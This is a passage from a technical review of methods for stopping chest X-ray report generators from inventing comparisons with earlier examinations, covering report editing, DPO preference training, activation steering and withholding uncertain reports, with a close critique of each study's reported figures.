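Ramesh and colleagues chose GILBERT to edit 226,759 MIMIC-CXR reports. They called the result MIMIC-PRO in their preprint and CXR-PRO in the published paper. *CXR-PRO* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) describes the public release, which has 371,951 machine-edited impressions for training. There are more impressions than reports, presumably because the file repeats an impression for each image. The release also has 2,188 test reports that a radiologist and two medical students edited by hand.

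After the editing, instances of the 18 keywords fell by 68% across the collection, from 259,376 to 82,074. These counts do not support the statement in the release's description that the editing removed nearly all references to earlier examinations.

| Keyword | Before | After | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 58,213 | 26,403 | 45% |
| Unchanged | 30,915 | 12,956 | 42% |
| Stable | 23,837 | 9,191 | 39% |
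| Prior | 17,526 | 3,025 | 17% |
| Worse | 9,651 | 490 | 5% |
| Removal | 6,445 | 6,048 | 94% |
| All 18 keywords | 259,376 | 82,074 | 32% |

These instance counts appear to contain a copying error for "interval" and "increased", so it is impossible to tell how often "increased" remained after the removal. The counts for individual keywords also do not add up to the totals. The before-and-after ratios are still a rough guide if the same program produced both columns.

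GILBERT removed most uses of "prior" and "worse" but left about four in ten uses of "stable" and of "unchanged". "Unchanged" is the comparison word that a model with no access to earlier examinations is most likely to produce.

### Retraining a retrieval model

To test the edited reports, Ramesh and colleagues retrained a version of CXR-RePaiR, which retrieves existing text to match an X-ray, and named the new model CXR-ReDonE. It converts the X-ray and each candidate text into lists of numbers, then picks the text whose numbers best match those of the X-ray. It can return a whole report or a set number of sentences.

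The next table compares training on original and edited reports. All scores use the hand-edited test reports as references.

| Retrieved text | BERTScore, original | BERTScore, edited | RadGraph F1, original | RadGraph F1, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole report | 0.2083 | 0.2160 | 0.0895 | 0.0925 |
| One sentence | 0.2129 | 0.2159 | 0.0838 | 0.0864 |
| Two sentences | 0.2292 | 0.2351 | 0.1045 | 0.1056 |
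| Three sentences | 0.2179 | 0.2254 | 0.1083 | 0.1112 |

All the BERTScore and RadGraph F1 scores rise, but each by less than 0.01. The abstract describes the two-sentence gain in BERTScore as a "2.57% absolute improvement", but the absolute gain is 0.0059, which is 2.57% of the original score. With two sentences, RadGraph F1 rises by 0.0011, which is less than the margin of error on either score, about 0.0024. The CheXbert-based measure rises by 0.004 to 0.019.

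As in the test by Banerjee and colleagues, a model that writes fewer comparisons scores better against edited references, so the small gains could come entirely from wording.

None of these scores counts comparisons, and the paper never reports how many the two models wrote. Ramesh and colleagues state that the retrained model produced "far fewer" references to earlier examinations, but they support this only with five pairs of example reports. Four of the five reports from the model trained on original reports contain a clear comparison, such as "stable" or "unchanged". The retrained model's five reports contain none of the 18 keywords, though one mentions a "known right hilar mass", which implies that someone had seen the mass before.

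Nguyen and colleagues later searched generated impressions for keywords that suggest any of five kinds of content a model could not know: comparisons, earlier procedures, conversations between doctors, image views and recommendations. They found at least one in 75.6% of CXR-RePaiR's reports and 51.8% of CXR-ReDonE's. This suggests that editing helped, but the figures do not separate comparisons from the other four kinds. The two systems also use different encoders, so editing may not explain the whole difference.

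### Deleting whole sentences

Quigley and colleagues used a simpler method for RadTex. They deleted every training sentence that contained "prior" or "compar" and retrained the model. The share of generated reports containing either string fell by 99.8% from 43.0% (to about four reports out of 5,159).

This is the largest reduction in any of these experiments, but the same text pattern was used to select the sentences to delete and to count the comparisons afterwards, so the result shows only that the model stopped using two strings. The published example from the final model still contains "stable" and "residual", words that imply an earlier examination.

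The CheXpert F1 score, which measures agreement on findings, fell by 4.0%. Quigley and colleagues do not specify whether the fall is relative or in percentage points. The final RadTex model scored 0.289 when writing without a prompt. On a score of that size, a relative fall of 4.0% would be about 0.01, while a fall of 4.0 percentage points would be 0.04.

The pneumonia report that Ramesh and colleagues reprint shows how deleting sentences can remove findings. Three of its five sentences contain "prior". Without them, the report no longer mentions the opacity, the pneumonia or the slightly enlarged heart. It still describes broken surgical wires as "unchanged from" a blank, because that sentence contains neither of the strings that trigger deletion. A model trained on the X-ray and this shortened report would learn to leave out the pneumonia.

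Training on the reduced reports did not make the image encoder worse. Quigley and colleagues measured how well it recognised nine types of finding, using the area under the curve (AUC), where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The encoder scored 78.7% after training on the original reports and 79.3% after training on the reduced ones. Quigley and colleagues suggested that rewriting the sentences, as Ramesh and colleagues had done with GPT-3, might reduce the loss in the reports.

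### Discarding whole reports

For Flamingo-CXR, Tanno and colleagues removed every MIMIC-CXR training example in which they detected a reference to an earlier study. Removing whole examples avoids leaving reports with broken sentences or missing findings. However, it makes the training set much smaller, with fewer patients who had repeated X-rays and who are more often seriously ill.

Discarding reports also makes the filter's mistakes a larger share of what is left. In the effusion example, 70 of 100 reports contain a comparison. If a filter misses one in ten of these, it discards 63 and keeps seven, along with the 30 without comparisons, so 19% of the remaining reports contain one. If an editor with the same error rate removes the comparisons but keeps all 100 reports, only 7% still contain one.

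Tanno and colleagues do not give the number of comparisons in the generated reports, but they print two versions of the report for the same X-ray. Without filtering, the model opened with "As compared to the previous radiograph" and described a newly inserted tube and unchanged opacities. With filtering, the only clear comparison left was "Mediastinal contours are stable".

Other published reports by Flamingo-CXR also contain comparisons. One describes mild edema as "worse in the interval", and another describes scarring after radiotherapy as "stable". The filter probably missed some comparisons in MIMIC-CXR. The model also learned from a collection of Indian hospital reports, and the paper does not mention filtering those for comparisons.

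### Rewriting by rule

Nguyen and colleagues tried to keep the findings that deletion loses. They wrote seven rules and had Flan-T5, a language model from Google, apply them one at a time. Four of the rules deal with comparisons:

- Remove explicit comparisons with earlier studies.
- Describe a new or worsened condition as present.
- Describe an unchanged or partly improved condition as present.
- Describe a resolved condition as absent.

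After each step, a program compared the sentence's CheXbert labels before and after the edit. If any label had changed, it undid the edit.

On 160 test sentences, 53.1% of the results exactly matched a version edited by hand. The figure for GILBERT was 18.8%, but the test was unfair to it because GILBERT removes only comparisons with earlier examinations, and 60 of the sentences tested the removal of other content, such as recommendations and conversations between doctors.

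Nguyen and colleagues also report that the edited sentences kept their original labels, with an F1 of 1.000. The label check guarantees this result, so the score is not evidence of good editing. The check may also undo correct edits. If CheXbert labels opacities as present in "resolved opacities", changing the text to "no opacities" changes the label, and the program restores the original wording.

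The share of training reports containing any of 21 comparison word stems fell from 52.6% to 30.5%, and GILBERT did slightly better. Some comparisons remain because Nguyen and colleagues told Flan-T5 to leave changes to organs alone. The rule that turns "new effusion" into "effusion" would otherwise turn "The heart has increased" into "The heart".

They then trained the language model LLaMA to write impressions from a list of findings, which a separate program had predicted from the X-ray. They tested three versions on 1,837 validation examples.

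| Training reports | Indication in the prompt | Impressions with a comparison keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 23.5% |
| Cleaned | Yes | 13.0% |
| Cleaned | No | 7.2% |

Cleaning reduced the share by a little under half. This experiment is the most informative because the first two versions differ only in their training reports and the count covers many kinds of comparison. Cleaning did not make the models worse at naming findings. F1 for conditions reported as present was 0.319 with the original reports and 0.318 with the cleaned reports, and for the five most common conditions it rose from 0.404 to 0.427.

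Removing the indication lowered the share further, probably because indications often hint at the patient's history. When one indication included "Evaluate interval change", the model answered "No significant change". When another mentioned a catheter "pulled yesterday", the model reported its "interval removal". The prompt supports this second comparison, but the keyword count still includes it as a hallucination.

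### Cleaning with newer language models

*Bringing CLIP to the Clinic*, a 2025 paper on matching medical images with text, uses a language model with a single prompt to remove comparisons. The prompt specifies a report on current findings only and lists terms to eliminate, including "stable", "new", "resolve", "elevate" and "expand". The paper also splits reports so that each sentence covers one finding or structure, which limits how much is lost if an editor has to delete a sentence.

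A model that follows this list literally will make mistakes. "Well expanded" lungs and an "elevated" diaphragm are both visible on a single X-ray, and removing "resolved" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A capable model may recognise these cases from context, but it cannot infer the size of a "stable" heart if the size is not in the report.

A language model's edits can also leave many comparisons behind. XrayGPT's developers used GPT-3.5 and a set of rules to remove references to earlier studies from its training reports. Nguyen and colleagues still found a comparison keyword in 53.8% of these reports, slightly more than in the uncleaned MIMIC-CXR training set. The two sets may cover different report sections, so the cleaning may still have had some effect.

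Human checking can catch such failures in small collections. For a test of medical chatbots, *MedHEval* (2025) used GPT-4 to edit 500 MIMIC-CXR reports, removing findings that came from the patient's history. People then checked the results, and 490 reports remained. Checking all 228,000 reports in MIMIC-CXR this way would take far more work. Banerjee and colleagues also used GPT-4 to edit reports, but mainly to create pairs of preferred and rejected reports for a different kind of training.

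### Does editing remove a useful ability?

Comparison is central to a radiologist's work, but a model that receives only one image cannot do it, so removing comparisons from the training reports takes away no real ability. Suppose that 1,000 patients have the X-ray from the effusion example, and that for 175 of them, comparison with an earlier X-ray shows that the effusion has grown. With sampling, a model trained on the original reports writes "increased" for 17.5% of patients, whatever their history. It therefore reports growth correctly for about 31 of the 175 and wrongly for about 144 of the other 825. With greedy decoding, it never reports growth. Editing the training reports prevents the 144 false statements that sampling produces, though it also removes the 31 that were right by chance.

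The objection is stronger for longitudinal models, which receive earlier X-rays and so need examples of real comparisons. CXR-PRO has lost most of these. Developers could keep both versions of each report, using the original when the earlier examination is available and the edited one when it is not. That would preserve the comparisons a model can learn to make, but the edited report would still lack the heart's size if the radiologist had described the heart only as stable.

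## Training a model to prefer reports without comparisons

Editing the training reports only helps if developers retrain the model on them. Developers can instead train a finished report generator further on pairs of reports, one with comparison statements and one without, so that it favours the version without. Banerjee and colleagues did this with their Llama 2 model, using a method called direct preference optimization (DPO), and the number of comparison lines fell by between 69% and 79%. Ordinary further training on the same edited reports barely changed the number.

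### From preferences to a loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO as a simpler form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the older procedure, people pick the better of two answers, and a separate reward model is trained to predict their choices. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, while staying close to its original version, the reference model.

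The theory section gave the solution to that last step. With a reward r and a limit of strength β, the best probabilities π(y | x) are proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where π_ref is the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues turned this around to express the reward in terms of the probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice. But Rafailov and colleagues also assume that people prefer the answer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Only the difference between the rewards matters, and Z(x) cancels out because both answers respond to the same prompt. The loss is minus the log of this probability, with y₁ as the preferred answer and y₂ as the rejected one:

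L = −log σ(β log [π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)])

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred report and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and small when it already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a model without adjusting the step size this way, and on a summarization task it wrote the word "when" over and over.

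DPO counts every token equally, but a comparison may occupy only one line of a report. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also tried a weighted loss. They replaced each log-probability with

f(π, y, x) = Σᵢ wᵢ log π(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where yᵢ is now the i-th piece of the report y. The weight wᵢ is 1 for text related to a comparison and γ for everything else. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary DPO, γ = 0.5 halves the weight of unrelated lines, and γ = 0 ignores them.

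### One pair of reports

Suppose a radiologist wrote, "Heart is enlarged. Consolidation has worsened. No pneumothorax. No change from prior image." This is the rejected report. The preferred version replaces the second sentence with "Consolidation is present" and omits the last one.

At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so the loss is log 2 = 0.69 for any γ. The next table shows made-up changes in log-probability, relative to the reference model, after some training.

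| Line | In the preferred report | In the rejected report |
|---|---|---|
| Heart is enlarged | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Consolidation is present / has worsened | +2.0 | −3.0 |
| No pneumothorax | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| No change from prior image | Absent | −4.0 |

With γ = 1, the changes add up to 2.3 for the preferred report and −8.2 for the rejected one. The gap is 10.5. Multiplying it by β = 0.1 gives 1.05, so the loss is −log σ(1.05) = 0.30. With γ = 0, only the consolidation line and the last line count. The gap is then 2.0 − (−7.0) = 9.0, and the loss is 0.34. With γ = 0.5, the loss is 0.32.

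Banerjee and colleagues introduced the weights because they were concerned that ordinary DPO would penalize correct lines in the rejected report. In the example, this concern applies to only some of those lines. The sentence about the heart comes before the first edit, so its probability is the same in both reports and cancels out for any γ. "No pneumothorax" follows different text in each report, so its probability doesn't cancel out. Ordinary DPO lowers its loss by making this correct sentence less likely after a comparison, and setting γ = 0 removes that incentive.

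Ignoring unrelated lines has a drawback when the only edit is a deletion. The preferred report then has no text that counts in training, so training makes the deleted line less likely without making any particular replacement more likely.

### How GPT-4 made the pairs

Banerjee and colleagues chose 20,000 MIMIC-CXR training reports with the string "compar" in the findings or impression. They asked GPT-4 to label each line by how much of it depended on an earlier examination. The prompt included examples chosen to match the comparison keywords in the report.

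| Label | Action | Training lines | With a keyword before editing | With a keyword after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Keep the line | 58,178 | 10,583 | 10,583 |
| Partial | Rewrite it | 37,591 | 36,627 | 12,586 |
| All | Delete it | 11,468 | 11,302 | 0 |
| Total | | 107,237 | 58,512 | 23,169 |

By this count, GPT-4 removed about 60% of the comparison lines. A third of the rewritten lines still contained a keyword. In one case, GPT-4 removed the reference to an earlier radiograph but left "increased opacity". Some of the other lines with keywords were false positives, such as "right lower lobe".

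Banerjee and colleagues dropped 162 reports with badly formatted GPT-4 output and 32 with no findings or impression remaining, leaving 19,806 pairs. They released a nearly identical set of 19,838 reports, along with edited validation and test reports, as *ReXPref-Prior* (Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). According to the dataset's usage notes, GPT-4 sometimes used unrealistic wording or deleted too much.

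The prompts included the comparison section where available, so many of them probably showed that an earlier examination existed. The preferred reports still left out most comparisons with it, which suits a model that never receives the earlier image. If developers later gave the model earlier images, this training could also suppress comparisons that those images supported.

### Fewer comparisons, but not always the same accuracy

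Banerjee and colleagues trained one model for each value of γ. They trained a fourth model by ordinary fine-tuning, which uses next-token prediction on the preferred reports alone. The table gives the keyword counts for the 1,383 test reports and the RadCliQ scores against the original reference reports.

| Model | Comparison lines per report | Reports with a comparison | RadCliQ (lower is better) |
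|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.34 | 51.6% | 1.39 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 56.0% | 1.01 |
| DPO, γ = 1 | 0.42 | 27.4% | 1.34 |
| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 20.9% | 1.42 |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 0.39 | 25.2% | 1.36 |

All three DPO models wrote far fewer comparisons, but between a fifth and just over a quarter of their reports still contained at least one. The number of comparison lines fell more steeply than the number of reports containing them, so the average among those reports dropped from 2.6 lines to about 1.3 to 1.5. This would happen if preventing one comparison also prevented others that would have followed from it.

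The medical readers counted comparison lines in the five models' reports on 33 randomly chosen examinations. They also checked each report for a major error, meaning a difference from the radiologist's original report that would probably affect the patient's treatment. The readers saw the reports in random order and did not know which model had generated each one.

| Model | Comparison lines per report | Reports with a comparison | Reports with a major error |
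|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.97 | 33% | 64% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.97 | 45% | 61% |
| DPO, γ = 1 | 0.52 | 24% | 64% |
| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.30 | 18% | 85% |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 0.39 | 18% | 70% |

The readers found a smaller improvement than the keyword program did. DPO reduced comparison lines by a factor of 1.9 to 3.2 by the readers' count and 3.2 to 4.8 by the program's, and the paper's abstract gives the program's figures. With only 33 examinations, the gap could be chance. But Banerjee and colleagues also used the program's count on validation reports, together with RadCliQ, to choose which saved version of each model to test, which may have made the program's figures slightly too favourable.

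The model with the fewest comparisons also made major errors in the most reports, 28 of 33, compared with 21 for the unmodified model. The readers judged the same examinations each time, so the strength of this evidence depends on how many reports became worse and how many became better, but the paper gives only the totals. The difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if at most one report improved. This model also had the worst results of the five on the automatic scores, RadCliQ and RadGraph.

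The other two DPO models made fewer comparisons without making many more major errors. With γ = 1, the share of reports with a major error stayed at 64%, and with γ = 0, two more reports had one. The review *Decoding large language models for radiology* describes the method as working "without compromising clinical accuracy", which fits the result for γ = 1 but not for γ = 0.5. None of these models was close to clinical use, because even with γ = 1 almost two thirds of the reports had a major error.

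It is unclear why the middle value of γ gave the most extreme results. Banerjee and colleagues report a single training run for each value, so the cause may be variation between runs rather than the weighting.

Research on DPO suggests one way it could add errors. The loss depends on the gap between the two reports, so it can fall even when both become less likely. In the earlier example, "is present" could lose 1.0 and "has worsened" 6.0, and the gap would be the same as before. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the lost probability then moves to answers outside the training pairs. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that when the preferred and rejected answers are similar in meaning, the words that gain the most probability often mean the opposite of the preferred one. For the consolidation line, that could mean "No consolidation". Pairs of reports that differ by a few words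 seem vulnerable to this, but Banerjee and colleagues did not report the probabilities needed to check.

### Why did ordinary fine-tuning fail?

Even after ordinary fine-tuning on the same edited reports, 56.0% of the model's reports contained a comparison. Quigley and colleagues had deleted sentences and restarted training, which almost eliminated the wording they searched for. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the DPO loss itself is necessary to suppress comparisons, but at least three other explanations are possible.

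The edited training reports still had 23,169 comparison lines, or 1.17 per report. Fine-tuning on them lowered the model's rate from 1.34 comparison lines per report to 1.28, and matching the training data would have lowered it only to 1.17.

DPO learns from the difference between the two versions of each report, which had an average of 2.95 and 1.17 comparison lines. If GPT-4 overlooked a comparison, the line appears in both versions and has little effect on the difference, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to write that line.

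An experiment on a much simpler behavior shows the same pattern. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model that normally averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
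| DPO, preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |

Fine-tuning brought the model closer to the number in the examples, while DPO moved it past that number in the preferred direction. Likewise, the DPO models of Banerjee and colleagues wrote 0.28 to 0.42 comparison lines per report, well below the 1.17 in the preferred reports. The DPO model with the 81.1 figure turned nearly every word into a heading, which is also a reason to be careful with DPO.

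The cleaning experiment by Nguyen and colleagues also fits this explanation. In that experiment, ordinary training did reduce comparisons, roughly in line with the number removed by cleaning.

Banerjee and colleagues trained every model with a very small learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the model. The maximum was 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the default that Rafailov and colleagues used for DPO. Banerjee and colleagues also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA commonly uses learning rates hundreds of times higher.

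However, the updates were large enough to change the reports. Fine-tuning improved RadCliQ from 1.39 to 1.01 and BLEU-1 from 0.24 to 0.31, far larger gains than those of any DPO model. A low learning rate might be part of the reason the model still made some comparisons, but it can't be the only reason.

The model already had a strong tendency to write comparisons from its earlier training on unedited reports, whereas Quigley and colleagues restarted training on reports without the sentences they had targeted. Ordinary fine-tuning does not directly penalize the old wording. When Hong, Lee and Thorne fine-tuned a small language model only on preferred chatbot answers in *ORPO* (2024), the rejected answers also became more likely.

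That model was still learning to write dialogue, so any suitable dialogue became more likely. A trained report generator has less left to learn about writing reports in general. Also, raising the probability of "present" after "consolidation is" takes probability away from other words at that position. Without a penalty, the model may unlearn the habit of inventing comparisons more slowly, but enough training on clean reports should still remove it.

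Leftover comparisons are the best-supported of the three explanations, because they account for both the small effect of fine-tuning and the large effect of DPO. They may not fully explain the results, however, because report generators often write fewer comparisons than their training reports contain, while the fine-tuned model wrote slightly more than the 1.17 in the edited reports it was trained on.

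The study also lacks an important control, ordinary fine-tuning on the unedited versions of the same reports. The originals averaged 2.95 comparison lines, so training on them could have pushed the model well above 1.34. If so, editing the reports prevented a large increase, and the result of 1.28 is less of a failure than it looks. Repeating the fine-tuning on fully cleaned reports, and at a higher learning rate, would help distinguish between the other explanations.

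The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's. DPO worked much better than ordinary fine-tuning when the editing was incomplete, but the results of Quigley and colleagues and of Nguyen and colleagues show that other training also reduces comparisons.

The two methods could also be combined. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the best accuracy scores, while DPO produced the fewest comparisons. When no suitable reference model exists, Rafailov and colleagues recommend creating one by training on the preferred answers, then applying DPO. Banerjee and colleagues applied DPO directly to the unmodified model, so they did not test this combination.

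### Later work

No replication of the study seems to have been published. Researchers have since applied preference training to radiology reports in several other ways, but mostly to improve accuracy in general, and some of their methods could encourage invented comparisons.

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) write in *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* that existing methods typically treat the radiologist's report as preferred and the model's own report as rejected. If the radiologist wrote "effusion unchanged" and the model wrote only "effusion", this training makes "unchanged" more likely. Banerjee and colleagues instead treated the radiologist's original as rejected and an edited copy of it as preferred.

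*CheXalign* (2024) ranks reports automatically by scoring them against the radiologist's report. Its rankings can therefore have the same weaknesses as those scores, including giving credit for a comparison that matches the radiologist's report by luck.

Hu and colleagues use a different kind of pair. GPT-4o rewrites the model's report to match the radiologist's findings while keeping the model's wording as far as possible. The program that guides the rewriting records whether each finding is present or absent and has no category for change. If the model wrote "unchanged", the word could therefore remain in the preferred version, and training would do little to discourage it.

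Their method also adds a second X-ray that matches the model's original report and reverses the preference for that image, so the model learns to favour the original report for the second X-ray and avoid it for the first. This should tie the findings more closely to the images, but it does little to discourage a habit that doesn't depend on the image, such as adding "unchanged" to every effusion.

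Reinforcement learning has mostly been used for goals other than reducing invented comparisons. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* tests rewards that measure overall report quality. Maeng and colleagues reward correct descriptions of change, but their model receives earlier examinations. Li and colleagues do target invented comparisons in single-image models, but they alter the model's internal activity as it writes rather than changing its parameters.

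## Steering a trained model and filtering its output

Developers can change what a trained model computes while it writes, withhold reports that seem unreliable, or delete comparisons from the finished text. None of these methods changes the model's parameters, and developers can switch them off when a patient's earlier images are available.

In the main study of this kind, Li and colleagues steered BiomedGPT away from comparisons, and a classifier's comparison score fell by a fifth. But the reports probably also became shorter, and the reported gain in accuracy is doubtful.

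### How steering works

At every layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Steering is based on the assumption that a tendency, such as comparing with earlier examinations, corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. If so, moving the hidden states in the opposite direction should weaken the tendency.

To find the direction, Li and colleagues paired original MIMIC-CXR impressions with the versions in CXR-PRO, from which GILBERT had deleted many comparisons. They found 84,631 pairs with different wording and used 5,000 of them in five steps:

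1. Run the model on the X-ray with each version of the report and record the hidden states at the last token.
2. Subtract the hidden states for the edited version from those for the original.
3. Have a language model split the reports into findings and sort the differences by type of change, such as improved, worsened, unchanged or device-related.
4. For each type, find the direction in which the differences vary most (the first principal component).
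5. Make these directions perpendicular to each other with a QR decomposition, average them and scale the result to length 1.

If h is a hidden state, v the resulting direction and λ the strength, the model continues writing with

h′ = ‖h‖ · u / ‖u‖, where u = h / ‖h‖ + λv

A negative λ moves the model away from comparisons. Suppose h has only two numbers, 3 for comparison and 4 for everything else, so its length is 5. With λ = −0.3, the first number falls to 1.8 and the second rises to 4.7, while the length stays at 5.

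Li and colleagues argue that clinical content differs between the types of change and cancels out in the average, leaving only the style of comparison. Averaging could have this effect, but first making the directions perpendicular with the QR step can weaken it. Suppose each of four directions is an equal mix of a shared comparison style and its own clinical content. Their plain average has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the shared style, where 1 is a perfect match. The QR step lowers this to 0.81 because each direction loses whatever it has in common with the ones before it. The step also doesn't make v perpendicular to clinical findings such as edema, since it makes the four directions perpendicular only to each other.

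### Results on BiomedGPT

The table shows some of the results for MIMIC-CXR impressions. FilBERT is the comparison classifier, and F1 is the average over 14 finding labels.

| Where the direction enters | Strength λ | FilBERT score | Share of text in cue phrases | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 0.2373 | 0.0081 | 0.2242 |
| Attention outputs | −0.3 | 0.1889 | 0.0079 | 0.3208 |
| All decoder layers | −0.3 | 0.2311 | 0.0046 | 0.3153 |
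| Extra token before the text | 0.0 | 0.2373 | 0.0081 | 0.2950 |

Li and colleagues prefer the second row, where the FilBERT score falls by 20% and F1 rises by 0.097. Random directions and directions with shuffled numbers did not reduce the FilBERT score, so the effect depends on the direction.

The last row casts doubt on the F1 gain. Its steering strength is listed as 0, and both comparison measures match the unsteered model to four decimal places, which suggests that the reports did not change. F1 should also have stayed the same, but it is 0.071 higher than for the unsteered model, which is 73% of the gain in the preferred setting. The researchers may have calculated F1 differently for the unsteered reports, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Compared with the last row, the preferred setting improves F1 by only 0.026.

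The study's stated primary measure of suppression, the share of text in cue phrases, barely changed in the preferred setting. Steering all layers reduced that share by 43% but hardly changed the FilBERT score, so which setting works better depends on the measure.

A third measure, the number of sentences with a cue phrase, fell by 26%, from 0.22 to 0.16 per report. If cue phrases still made up the same share of the text, the reports must have become about a quarter shorter. This estimate is rough because the published shares contain errors, but in the printed examples, steering also cut four reports from a total of 142 words to 32.

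In one of them, the unsteered model described a moderate-to-large left effusion, a small right effusion, severe enlargement of the heart and pacemaker leads. The steered report reads, in full, "mild pulmonary edema with bilateral pleural effusions". In another, steering removed the mention of pulmonary edema, which the radiologist had also reported, and changed the vein in which the report placed a catheter tip. The listed F1 for that report still rises from 0.84 to 0.85. Steering changed findings as well as comparisons in these reports, although Li and colleagues call the method surgical.

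The training pairs may explain the shortening. GILBERT can only delete words, so the edited version in each pair is shorter than the original. The direction from edited to original reports may therefore represent length as well as comparison. Random directions do not test for this, so a better control would be a direction built from pairs in which one version lacks sentences unrelated to comparison.

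Li and colleagues use RadGraph F1 to check that the clinical content stayed intact, but the score was 0.0035 before steering and 0.0026 after, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores this close to zero cannot show that steering preserved anything. They may also be faulty, since the study reports 0.0000 for LLaVA-Med without steering, whereas *CCD* reports 0.076 for the same model's findings sections.

The study therefore suggests that steering modestly reduced BiomedGPT's comparisons, by a fifth to a quarter, at least partly because the model wrote less. It does not show that steering removed only comparisons or made the findings more accurate.

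### Other datasets and models

Li and colleagues also applied the direction from MIMIC-CXR to two other collections:

| Collection | FilBERT score | Share of text in cue phrases | Sentences with a cue phrase | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert Plus | 0.223 → 0.153 | 0.158 → 0.172 | 0.18 → 0.17 | 0.303 → 0.323 |
| IU X-ray | 0.198 → 0.124 | 0.166 → 0.120 | 0.24 → 0.14 | 0.412 → 0.416 |

The IU X-ray result is more convincing because all three comparison measures fell and F1 stayed about the same. On CheXpert Plus, the FilBERT score fell by 31%, but the share of cue phrases rose and the sentence count hardly changed.

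Only the steering direction came from MIMIC-CXR, not its strength or the place where it was applied in the model. The best results used attention outputs at a strength of −0.5 for CheXpert Plus and all layers at −0.1 for IU X-ray. The paper describes no separate cases for choosing these settings, so the results may be somewhat too favourable. A hospital using the method would also have to tune it.

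The same method raised the FilBERT score on MIMIC-CXR when applied to a smaller generator with a two-layer decoder. In one setting, the steered reports contained no cue phrases, yet their FilBERT score rose from 0.27 to 0.46, so at least one of the two measures must have failed on that text.

Steering had no effect on LLaVA-Med's comparison scores or F1. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's design, which places image information before the text as extra tokens, whereas BiomedGPT's decoder accesses the image repeatedly through cross-attention. A simpler explanation is that LLaVA-Med's reports contained almost no comparisons before steering, so there was little to suppress.

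Work on MAIRA-2, which also feeds image tokens to its language model, suggests that this design does not prevent steering. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) searched for directions without paired reports, using a sparse autoencoder. This second network expresses each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a set of 16,384. GPT-4o then described the text on which each feature was active, and labelled one feature as describing findings without comparison to prior images.

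Strengthening that feature changed "lung volumes are lower" to "lung volumes are low" and removed the reference to a prior study. It also changed "unchanged" to "unremarkable" for the outline of the heart and nearby structures. The automatic judge scored this as a perfect edit, although a heart that is unchanged since the last examination can still be enlarged. MAIRA-2 was given earlier examinations when they were available, so the deleted comparisons may have been genuine.

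Strengthening another feature, for interval change, increased comparisons instead. With the same X-ray as input, a report that had only noted small effusions now described them as "new compared to the prior exam". But control was poor. Across the features that Bouzid and colleagues tested on 7,906 examinations, unintended changes were more common than intended ones, and about 35% of reports did not change. No feature produced only the intended change in more than 11.3% of reports.

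### What the attention maps show

Li and colleagues also looked at where on the X-ray the cross-attention of BiomedGPT was strongest as it wrote particular words. The attention was concentrated on the windpipe for "endotracheal" and on the heart for "cardiopulmonary". For "unchanged" and "stable", it was spread out or fell on the background and on support devices. They conclude that the model's use of "unchanged" and "stable" is driven by habits of language rather than by the image.

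Four maps are weak evidence for this, and one of them can be read another way. The word "unchanged" in that example came from a sentence about support devices, so in attending to the devices the model was attending to the subject of the sentence. The devices may also have been a clue that the patient had earlier X-rays.

The choice of words is also a problem, because "endotracheal" names a place and "stable" does not. A fairer test would compare "stable" with "normal" or "enlarged" in sentences about the same heart, across many reports. Even then, attention weights do not show why the model chose a word, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that finding out would take further experiments.

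### Withholding uncertain reports

Another approach treats disagreement as a warning. If a model writes very different reports about the same X-ray, it is probably unsure. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, tested this on two generators, including one called RaDialog. They generated a report r, sampled ten more, r₁ to r₁₀, and calculated its uncertainty as

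U = (1/10) Σₜ (1 − GREEN(r, rₜ))

GREEN normally compares a generated report with a radiologist's, but here it compares the model's reports with each other. Withholding the most uncertain 20% of RaDialog's reports raised the average GREEN score against the radiologists' reports by 10%.

Wang and colleagues then searched the remaining reports for the 43 word fragments from Banerjee and colleagues. As they withheld more reports, the share of remaining reports with a fragment and the number of fragments per report fell. Withholding reports at random had no such effect. They show the decline only in graphs.

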